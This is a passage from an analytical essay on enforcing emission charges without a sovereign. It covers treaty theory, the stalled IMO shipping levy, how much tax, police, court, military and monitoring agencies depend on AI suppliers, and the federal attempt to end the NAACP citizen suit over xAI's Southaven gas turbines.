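States already make agreements without a sovereign above them, and the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) describes a problem that the example of the ten firms left out. Each firm complied because it believed that one cheat would end the agreement for everyone. Barrett assumes that after a member leaves, the others do whatever is best for them, which usually means keeping the agreement going.

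Suppose the ten polluters are countries with the same costs as before, and that each tonne does $4 of harm in every country. A country acting alone cuts 4 tonnes, because cutting another would cost it more than the $4 of harm it would avoid. If all ten join a treaty and count the harm to every member, each cuts 40 tonnes and is $800 a year better off than if nobody cut anything.

If one country leaves, the other nine still gain by cutting 36 tonnes each. The country that left cuts only 4, benefits from the others' cuts and is $1,304 better off. Every member has the same incentive to leave, and countries keep leaving until three remain. Those three cut 12 tonnes each and the other seven cut 4 each, for a total of 64 tonnes, compared with 400 under the full treaty and 40 with no treaty. A treaty that starts with a hundred countries also shrinks to three.

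Under other assumptions about costs and harm, Barrett finds that a large treaty can survive, but mainly when it achieves little that countries wouldn't have done anyway. A treaty can achieve more if its members want to carry out the punishment it threatens. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Once most producers had joined, an outsider lost suppliers and customers. Members also had strong reasons to act because a thinner ozone layer would have caused skin cancer among their own citizens.

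The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had no trade ban. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. But countries negotiated their own limits for the next period, and any member could leave with a year's notice.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to keep its average emissions between 2008 and 2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they ended up well above that target. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would withdraw, saying compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could formally find Canada in breach. Other members criticised the decision but imposed no penalty.

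### The charge on shipping emissions

Governments are now trying to agree on an emissions charge for ships, which produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions (IMO 2025).

The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) explains how the price would work. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnage would face two targets for the greenhouse gas intensity of their fuel, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund. Ships that beat the stricter target would earn surplus units, and ships using nearly emission-free fuels could receive payments from the fund.

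The framework still needed a second vote to become binding, and the United States set out to prevent it. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues rejected the framework as a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). A week before the October vote, the American government spoke of "imposing costs on countries" that supported the framework, according to AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025). The shipping news site gCaptain listed the possible penalties, including closing American ports to those countries' ships, restricting visas and sanctioning officials.

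On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The ship inspection company Bureau Veritas recorded that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, so it would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April.

Punishment without a sovereign worked here, but it targeted the countries that wanted to cut emissions. A few of Ostrom's players did much the same when they fined the most restrained members of their group. The theory of decentralised punishment gives no reason to expect that punishers will favour lower emissions. The advantage goes to those who can hurt others with little harm to themselves, and many ships need to enter US ports. Tuvalu and other Pacific island states have a strong interest in lower emissions but little to threaten anyone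 with. They originally proposed a flat levy on all shipping emissions. Tuvalu's foreign minister now talks of taking the fight to the International Court of Justice, which also has no police to enforce its rulings.

The charge is still not law. The latest talks ended in London on 4 December 2026 without a vote, and the adjourned session never resumed (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Delegates agreed only on the outline of a new text and will negotiate it in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Most countries still supported the core of the original design and a handful blocked it, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The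 United States wants a voluntary reward scheme instead, in which liquefied natural gas would count as an alternative fuel (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

The new outline is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with one, which would split in two at an unspecified date, and leaves the numbers undecided. A company that missed its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. It might then profit from missing the target, because those investments could earn a return.

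Barrett's theory predicts this kind of trade, in which an agreement keeps its members by requiring less of them. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a similar reason when he defended the decision not to force a vote. He told reporters that a vote could have complicated later work on guidelines and on verifying compliance, for which the IMO needs the cooperation of the countries that would have lost. But the theory explains only part of the deadlock. It assumes that all countries want lower emissions and differ only over who should pay, whereas Saudi Arabia and the United States sell the oil that the charge is meant to help replace.

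The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants one binding set of global rules in force by 2029 if possible, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). An owner who pays for cleaner fuel loses business to rivals who don't, unless everyone has to pay. In principle the owners could promise one another to use cleaner fuel, but the chamber wants governments to make the rule.

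It also wants that rule to replace regional charges such as the European Union's, which already makes shipping companies hand over permits for their emissions. The EU did not need other countries' agreement to impose its charge. If a company repeatedly fails to hand over its permits, European governments can ban its ships from their ports.

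## How far tax offices, police, courts and armies now depend on AI firms

A European port can turn a ship away without help from an AI company. The sceptics' case depends on how many other enforcers could also do their work without such help. Public records from 2025 and 2026 cover tax and policing in the United States and Britain fairly well, but are sketchier on courts, armies and environmental agencies. They show no state that has lost a step of enforcement to an AI company, but they do show agencies losing the staff who could do the work by hand.

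### Which suppliers would owe an emission charge

A supplier gains directly from weakening an emission charge only if it would have to pay the charge, so suppliers that burn fuel matter most. xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX, runs its own gas turbines at data centres around Memphis. The European and British carbon markets generally cover sites whose fuel-burning equipment has a combined capacity above 20 megawatts of heat, so a large data centre can need permits even for the diesel generators it keeps for power cuts. It doesn't need permits for electricity from the grid, because the power station is responsible for those.

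Software companies such as Palantir and Salesforce burn little fuel themselves, but they matter here when their products run on an emitting company's models or in its data centres. In November 2024, for example, Palantir and Anthropic announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud. An agency that bought this from Palantir would depend on all three companies, of which Amazon almost certainly burns the most fuel.

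Some public bodies build their own systems. These can be wrong too, but no polluter owns them.

### Tax collection

The fullest record is for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 126 AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 43 dealt with fraud or unpaid tax, and 18 of the 43 were already operating. Most of them give a tax return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to open one. Contractors were involved in about 80 percent of all 126 uses.

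Palantir is the best known of the contractors. IRS criminal investigators have used its software since 2018 to search tax returns, bank statements and other federal data for leads, at a cost of more than $130 million, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026). Contract papers published in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* describe agents keeping evidence and approvals in Windows folders on their individual computers, and physical evidence in locked filing cabinets. This is a poor way to run an investigation, but it leaves the files in the agency's own hands. Palantir is now working on a single system to bring these records together, which the agency will find harder to stop using.

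The IRS is also piloting an AI agent to work on suspected fraud cases that other software has flagged. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency wants the agent to read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee to decide. An official told Bracken that people would always make the judgments. But an employee who sees only the case the agent built can't easily notice if the agent left out, for example, a gas bill that contradicts a data centre's reported emissions.

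Employees could do all this themselves if there were enough of them. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount stayed mostly unchanged in 2026 despite more than 4,000 hires (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). It also lost people who understood the software. The cuts removed 63 employees who worked on AI in the research unit, which helps other offices build and use it, and more than three-quarters of the team that oversees AI.

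So far, the cuts have also slowed the IRS's use of AI. The agency's technology office paused its support for 10 of the 11 AI projects it had been working on. An official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy one model for choosing returns to audit, because it might not have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for training later models. For now, the shortage of auditors limits enforcement more than any AI supplier does, and this would benefit any firm that owed an emission charge, whether or not it sold AI.

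The IRS doesn't always know where it depends on a supplier. Its officials were unaware that the company ID.me used AI to verify taxpayers' identities. Its criminal investigators had left several contracted AI tools out of the agency's inventory, partly because they found the rules on commercial tools unclear. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general reported that four of five AI uses it had examined had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Managers said they had checked the data but had not made recording the checks a priority. Without test results, an office would struggle to show that an update had made its software more lenient towards one taxpayer.

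In October 2026 Salesforce won a 15-year contract worth up to £2 billion with HMRC, the British tax authority (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). Salesforce's AI agents will handle routine administration, sort taxpayers' queries and send the complicated ones to specialists. Salesforce says trained HMRC staff will take part in every decision about a taxpayer. Quantexa, a British software company, will supply risk scores and look for hidden fraud networks. It also has a separate £175 million contract with HMRC until March 2034 (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades*).

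Neither company is a big polluter. Microsoft comes closer, because its data centres have large generators. *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build “sovereign” AI and data platform* (Horton, 2026) reports that HMRC is rolling out 29,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. HMRC already collects a carbon charge on fossil fuels that companies burn to generate electricity. But an office assistant has much less influence on a tax bill than a system that scores returns, and HMRC's staff worked without Copilot until recently.

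### Police and bailiffs

American police agencies are adopting AI faster than they are checking it. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the US Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025, 188 of them active, and that about 62 percent of the deployed uses served law enforcement. The FBI, part of the department, went from 19 uses in 2024 to 50 in 2025, including facial recognition and tools for sorting large amounts of data. FedScoop found that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the government's required risk-management steps. The FBI's chief AI officer said at a conference that the bureau had approved 139 uses by August 2026 (FedScoop, 2026).

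These inventories count uses but show little about how much police rely on each one. Axon's Draft One, for example, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. It launched in 2024 on an OpenAI model, so police forces that bought it relied on OpenAI as well as Axon. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model, officers would have gone back to typing their own reports.

London's Metropolitan Police wanted to pay Palantir about £50 million over two years for software, but Mayor Sadiq Khan blocked the deal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir*. The mayor's office objected that the force had approached only one supplier and could not show that the price was fair. The force replied that it faced a £125 million shortfall and the loss of 1,150 posts, and needed the software to maintain its service with fewer people.

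The force had not yet come to rely on the software, so refusing it was fairly easy. Giving it up would have been much harder for a force that had already let 1,150 people go because it was counting on the software. Five forces in the East Midlands are also giving up a Palantir tool, after the regional unit that ran the trial decided not to continue, according to Amin (2026), in *Revealed*. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that other work with Palantir continues, including tools that would let British investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data.

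Collecting an unpaid emission charge requires little AI. To seize a company's equipment, bailiffs need a court order, an address and enough officers to enter the site. Freezing a bank account requires the bank's cooperation, and the bank may depend on a cloud company, but it can follow a written order without AI. Police need AI most when they are looking for somebody or searching millions of records, and a company with a large data centre is easy to find.

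### Courts

Courts have used AI mostly as a drafting aid. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that blocked a state law against diversity programmes. The order contained invented citations and other errors. Wingate replaced it within days and later told the Senate that a law clerk had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI search service. On appeal, a judge asked how the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

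The appeal is reassuring because it shows that other lawyers and judges can find errors in a court's reasoning. The same clerk could have written the order without Perplexity. But a biased summary would be harder to catch than an invented case, since every citation in it might be real.

Government lawyers' use of AI may create a larger conflict of interest. The Justice Department's Civil Division, which represents the government in lawsuits, reported one AI use in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and it is exploring how AI could combine evidence and claims, according to FedScoop. If the division sued an AI company for an unpaid emission charge, it might use that company's model to sort the evidence against it. The simplest precaution would be to use a competitor's model for that case.

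### Armed forces

Armies rely on AI suppliers more heavily than tax offices or courts do. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps American officers choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. An American army corps that uses Maven could not quickly find enough people to replace it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the corps needed about 20 people with Maven to match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

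The Pentagon has tried not to depend on one company's models. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had alternatives when it excluded Anthropic the following year.

An army that can't choose targets abroad without Palantir may still be able to enforce a tax at home, because soldiers protecting officials from a company's guards would not need targeting software. This would change if the government replaced the soldiers with machines that run on one supplier's models, a scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Present contracts are mainly for intelligence, planning and office work, and the soldiers who would protect officials are still people.

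### Environmental monitoring

Emissions measurement still depends more on the polluters than on AI companies. American power companies own the monitors in their chimneys, and the EPA checks the readings with its own software. A power company that wanted to cheat would sooner tamper with its own equipment than buy an AI company.

Public satellites offer a separate check. The European Union's Copernicus programme publishes its satellites' measurements of gases such as methane and nitrogen dioxide. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses AI to help analysts find large methane leaks in satellite data, mostly from oil and gas sites, and alerts the government and the company responsible. UNEP reported in October 2025 that governments and companies had replied to about 12 percent of its alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier. Nobody punished the polluters these satellites detected,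 as was the case in Surat before monitor readings could lead to fines.

Many researchers and public agencies process satellite images on Google Earth Engine, and Google itself has data centres with their own generators. The images come from public satellites, however, so an agency that distrusted Google's results could download them and process them elsewhere. Satellites are much worse at measuring carbon dioxide from a single row of gas turbines than at spotting a large methane leak. For turbines, an agency would probably get a better figure from the gas supplier's bills.

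A government can stop measuring emissions without any supplier's involvement. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to stop requiring most large emitters to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The agency was unwilling rather than unable to keep collecting the reports, since it had done so for more than a decade.

### When suppliers refused

One well-known dispute shows how a supplier's refusal can affect a public body. In 2022 SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukraine's government and army online after Russia invaded. Months later, Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with sea drones, and he refused. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer treats this as a private citizen changing the course of a war.

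Musk has said that SpaceX switched nothing off, because Starlink had never been active around Crimea. In his account, Ukraine wanted to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor, and activating Starlink there would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In both accounts, he made the decision and Ukraine had no comparable network. It is much less certain whether one cancelled attack changed the course of the war.

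The other dispute involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. By that autumn the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, from a company that the German government owns.

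Musk said he feared escalation, and Microsoft was dealing with its own government's sanctions. Neither was trying to avoid a tax or a fine, but both cases matter for the credibility of a state's threats because they show that a public body can lose a service for reasons it can't control. The court could switch suppliers, since many companies provide email and word processing. Ukraine relied on thousands of satellites, which are much harder to replace.

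### What it would take to switch

HMRC's timetable shows how slowly a tax office can change suppliers. For the contract that Salesforce eventually won, HMRC gave suppliers until 8 August 2025 to come forward and expected to decide by 9 April 2026. The award was announced on 15 October 2026, more than 14 months after the deadline, and HMRC's old systems still had to be moved.

The tax office in the earlier example lost $50,000 a day without its audit system. If it took as long as HMRC did just to choose a replacement, its total loss would grow from $9 million to about $22 million. A government could skip much of the procedure in an emergency, but the IRS might still be slow because its purchasing office lost more than 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025.

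Competition for these contracts varies a great deal. Palantir won a contract worth up to $2.25 million for an IRS system that helps select cases, and HigherGov lists the award as full and open competition. HMRC is paying BAE Systems about £280,000 for a one-year pilot on detecting deliberate tax evasion, according to its contract notice (HMRC, 2026), which keeps a possible rival to Quantexa working in the field. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, talked only to Palantir. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, used newly surfaced disclosures to put the current total of Palantir's British public contracts at £992 million, well above earlier counts.

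HMRC has left suppliers before. It replaced a decades-old outsourcing arrangement and now spends £1 million a year less on contractors, according to Koopman (2026), in *HMRC claws back £1m cutting ties with outside tech suppliers*. HMRC awarded the Salesforce contract under the Procurement Act 2023, which lets a public body end a contract if the supplier is convicted of an offence that did significant harm to the environment. A long contract also makes a sudden exit expensive for the supplier. But HMRC could not safely end the contract without a replacement, and the contract's length gives rivals little reason to keep one ready.

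An AI model is usually easier to replace than the software around it. The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini can cut a customer off because they control the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. An agency that downloads an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever the developer does later. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

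A six-month lag behind the newest AI models would hardly matter to the IRS, whose main file of business taxpayers still runs on a 60-year-old programming language. It might matter much more to an army whose enemy had a newer model. Many Western governments would refuse to run a Chinese model on tax records, and Amazon could in principle have trained Ergo to favour Amazon. But an agency with its own copy of a model would at least decide when to update it.

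The tax office is in a better position to charge polluters than the size of the contracts suggests. The platform that holds an agency's records and organises its work is the hardest part to replace, but the companies that sell these platforms, such as Palantir, Salesforce and Quantexa, would owe little in emission charges. The companies with turbines and generators mostly supply models, which are easier to replace because both Palantir and Salesforce let customers choose between several suppliers. Hosting is the exception. Moving a platform out of Amazon's or Microsoft's data centres could take many months, and the few other companies that could host it also have generators.

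The following ratings are rough judgements for the United States and Britain in December 2026.

| Function | Degree of dependence on AI firms | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | Moderate and rising. Software ranks returns and officials open audits, but the IRS has far fewer staff than in 2024. | Models are easy to replace. Platforms and hosting can take more than a year. |
| Policing | Moderate for searching large amounts of data, low for seizing property. | Forces can leave pilots easily, but not systems that have replaced staff. |
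| Courts | Low. Judges and clerks can work without AI. | Easy for drafting tools, slower for email and office software. |
| Armed forces | High for choosing targets abroad, low for protecting officials at home. | Several companies supply models, but Maven would be hard to replace. |
| Environmental monitoring | Low. Agencies depend more on the polluters' own meters. | Fairly easy where public satellites or fuel bills give a second figure. |

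## Whether supplying military AI protects a firm from enforcement

A polluting AI company might hope that the armed forces it supplies will protect it from regulators. The closest real case so far is a lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi. In 2026 the American government asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, partly because the armed forces use the defendant's model. The court refused, but it hasn't stopped the turbines.

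### The turbines at Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI needed a great deal of electricity for its data centres around Memphis. In *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, the law professor James Coleman (2026) describes xAI as one of several developers that would rather generate their own power than wait for the grid. The company set up a plant of mobile gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

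The plant began with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025, according to Lin of Mississippi Today. The lawsuit covers 27 turbines, which the law firm Mitchell Williams says xAI installed between August and December of that year. Gizmodo reported a total of 57 by mid-May 2026. The plaintiffs say the turbines in their complaint can generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for 400,000 homes.

The plant stands half a mile from houses and a mile from an elementary school. When the suit began, Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the plaintiffs, said the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. By October, Earthjustice's estimate for nitrogen oxides had risen to more than 5,000 tons (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*,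 2026).

These figures come from one side of the case and describe what the plant could emit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports the company's answer that the area meets federal air standards and that the turbines have caused no breach. That would not be a defence against an emission charge, which a firm owes on every tonne it emits, however clean the surrounding air is.

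But the Southaven dispute is about whether xAI needed permission under the Clean Air Act, not about an emission tax or a permit market. The Act requires a company to get official permission before it builds or runs a large source of pollution. A company can't buy this permission from another firm, and nobody has charged xAI for the tonnes it emits.

Mississippi's environment department had decided that xAI didn't need a permit. The state exempts mobile generators that run for less than a year, and the department accepted that the turbines were mobile and temporary. The plaintiffs reply that dozens of turbines feeding the same data centres work as a stationary power plant.

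The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation and the lead plaintiff, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It brought a citizen suit, in which private parties enforce a public law against a violator. Plaintiffs generally have to give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' warning, so that officials can bring their own case first. The NAACP gave its warning on 13 February, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and neither the state nor the federal government acted. On 6 May the NAACP asked for an immediate order to stop the turbines while the case continued.

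The NAACP wants the turbines shut off until xAI has permits and better pollution controls, and it wants a penalty of $124,426 for each day of violation. One violation lasting two years would cost about $91 million. xAI says losing the turbines would cost it billions, so it would do better to pay that penalty than to switch them off. The shutdown is therefore the more serious threat, unless the court counts each turbine as a separate violation, in which case two years of penalties on the original 27 would come to about $2.5 billion.

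### A second enforcer

Coleman quotes the Supreme Court as saying that citizen suits are meant to let citizens enforce the law "when the government cannot or will not command compliance". Enforcement dependence is one way a government can be unable to enforce the law, and regulatory capture is one way it can be unwilling.

The earlier tax example illustrates how much a second enforcer could reduce emissions. A firm that supplied the tax office's audit system faced only a 5 percent chance of a penalty and emitted 89 tonnes instead of 60. Suppose its neighbours have an independent 20 percent chance of proving what it emits and winning the same penalty. The firm's chance of having to pay is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent, and it emits only 61 tonnes.

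If the government can call off the neighbours' suit, emissions go back to 89 tonnes. The government would have a motive to call it off, because an official who skipped an audit for fear of losing the AI supplier would fear a private lawsuit for the same reason.

Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* refers to thousands of citizen suits in the United States over several decades, with billions of dollars in fines and settlements. Private plaintiffs still can't carry out every step of enforcement. They can hire experts to estimate emissions and present the results to a judge. But the fines normally go to the US Treasury, and if a company defied a court order, the marshals who would enforce it work for the Justice Department.

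### The Justice Department's argument

In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The government can normally stop a citizen suit by prosecuting the violator itself, but here it did not intend to prosecute anyone. According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that a court must dismiss it.

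The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit as of right. Under the federal rules of procedure, a plaintiff may withdraw a case before the defendant has answered it, and xAI had not yet answered. The department argued that once it had joined as a plaintiff, it could withdraw the whole case, including the NAACP's part.

The department supported this reading by citing the Constitution, which gives the president the power to carry out federal law. In the department's view, that power includes deciding not to enforce a law against a particular company, so a private group that sought fines for the Treasury against the government's wishes would be taking that decision away from the president. The department accepted that people may sue for compensation when a company breaks a law, but pointed out that the Clean Air Act offers plaintiffs none.

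To explain why it wanted the case to end, the department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War. He called the company's model, Grok, one of "only four" leading proprietary models that could support national security work, and one of "just three" suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. Both numbers appear in accounts of the case, and Coleman uses the narrower count of three.

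As an example, Stanley wrote that Grok, working through Palantir's Maven system, had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. He warned that a shortage of electricity or computing power could prevent the military from deploying and improving its version of the model. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

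### How the courts responded

Judge Debra Brown, who is hearing the case, did not rule on the government's motion over the summer. On 18 September the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. It also asked the appeals court to pause the case. On 12 October xAI filed a brief in support, stating that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict and that Grok would practically stop working without the turbines. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case because Brown had not yet ruled.

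The judge ruled on 19 October that the government could join the NAACP's suit, but she found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let it dismiss the case. She did not share the government's constitutional doubts, and held that its appeal had been premature.

The government tried again four days later with its own complaint. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government asked Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over its objection. In June the Justice Department had written of AI innovation that "supports" military operations, but now it called this innovation "essential" to them.

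On 30 October Brown rejected the company's own attempt to end the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the Act entitles the NAACP to sue and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She answered the constitutional objection by reasoning that citizen plaintiffs aren't using the president's power, because they sue in their own name and seek penalties that make up for harm to themselves.

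Brown was deciding only whether the case could go on, so xAI can still contest the facts. The decision weakens the company's main defence, but The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* goes further and describes it as a ruling that the plant likely violated state air rules.

Meanwhile, the company has been able to keep its turbines. On 31 July, Campbell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* that full removal would take a year, so the last might leave in summer 2027, about two years after the first ones started. By October the company had removed nearly a dozen, under a schedule that the state can enforce. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld its approval of 41 permanent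 turbines at the site in November.

By early December no outlet had reported a decision on the shutdown request, the government's new complaint or whether xAI had broken the law. The delay helps xAI, which needs the temporary turbines mainly until the permanent ones are ready. It could lose the case after that point, when a shutdown would hurt it less, and owe only the penalties.

The government may also do better in a higher court. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges raised doubts about private enforcement of federal law. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, but one of their reasons was that the government had supported that suit. David Adelman, a law professor in Texas, told the Associated Press that he would once have given such a challenge almost no chance of succeeding. He now thinks the Supreme Court might accept it.

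### Why the government took xAI's side

The official reason, military need, is partly believable, because a sudden shutdown could interrupt work on a model that officers were using in a war. In the earlier condition for a credible threat, the supplier threatens to withhold its AI. Here the company did not have to threaten to withhold Grok, because a court order to stop the turbines could itself interrupt the service.

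But the evidence of dependence is incomplete. In the passages that the Justice Department quotes, Stanley doesn't say where the military's version of Grok runs. By his own count, two other models can handle critical work on the most secret networks. The department also opposed every remedy the NAACP had asked for, including fines. Military need can't easily explain its opposition to fines, since xAI could pay them without turning off any turbines.

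The department also told the court that judges had no role in reviewing its reasons. If that is right, the government could end a citizen suit against a paper mill as easily as one against a military supplier, so the legal theory does not depend on the military argument. That argument helped explain the motion to the public and perhaps to the judge.

Political alliance is another possible explanation. Musk was the largest donor to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, although the two men quarrelled publicly in 2025. Before the motion, Harvard EELP had identified the case as one where the government might help an ally. Kym Meyer of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the plaintiffs, said in a statement published by the NAACP that the motion would let "well-connected corporations" pollute without consequences. The motion came days after SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public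 in the largest listing in history, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). A shutdown then would have been especially awkward for investors. This evidence is circumstantial, and officials who only wanted more AI would have had reason to file the same motion.

The case also belongs to a broader campaign against citizen suits. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, an Associated Press report that Fortune published in August, counted four pending federal cases that challenge such suits. He named two, the xAI case and one against Springfield, a Tennessee town of about 19,000 people. The environmental group Tennessee Riverkeeper accuses the town of letting sewage into a creek. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, is defending the town and makes much the same constitutional argument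 as xAI.

Springfield's sewage plant is a rough comparison for xAI because it has no military role. The administration supports the argument that the town's lawyers are making, but neither Phillis nor Beveridge & Diamond reports that it asked a court to dismiss that suit. On the available evidence, xAI received more help than Springfield. But Springfield also lacks a famous owner, a data centre and a power plant, so the comparison can't show whether xAI's military role explains the difference.

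Other energy companies have received less visible help. Phillis cites federal guidance that allows enforcement that could slow energy projects only in extreme cases, such as an imminent and substantial threat to health. Even a gas plant that supplied no data centre could benefit from that guidance. xAI's case seems special because the government tried to stop private plaintiffs from seeking enforcement that it had declined to pursue itself.

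Coleman sees little that is special about AI here. He reads the case as part of an old dispute over energy permits. A large project needs dozens of approvals, and any agency or court can stop it by withholding one, so presidents look for ways to clear obstacles from projects they like. They also obstruct projects they dislike. The Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits, also citing national security.

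That example makes the security argument for xAI less convincing, since the government has used similar language both to stop power projects and to protect them. Coleman's reading also explains Mississippi's role well. The state had approved the permanent turbines in March, so from its point of view the lawsuit threatened a project that would soon have the permits it needed. His reading explains less well why the government chose this suit to make an argument it had never made before.

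Military reliance probably made the case more urgent and gave the government its best public justification. It seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the government asked for far more than the military needed. Officials could have requested time to connect other power sources, or accepted fines and pollution controls. Instead they claimed a right to end any Clean Air Act citizen suit they disliked, which fits the wider campaign better than military need.

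### The supplier that the Pentagon punished

The military's use of Claude did not protect Anthropic. The dispute over limits on that use, described earlier, reached a crisis just as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven was running Claude at the time, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon still declared Claude a supply-chain risk within a week of the first strikes.

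The Pentagon punished a supplier even though it was a bad time to do so. Having alternatives must have helped. Stanley credits Grok with working through Maven in the same war, so the Pentagon apparently had at least one other model in the system from which it was telling staff to remove Claude. It also allowed six months for the removal, so nobody had to do it during the first attacks.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood.

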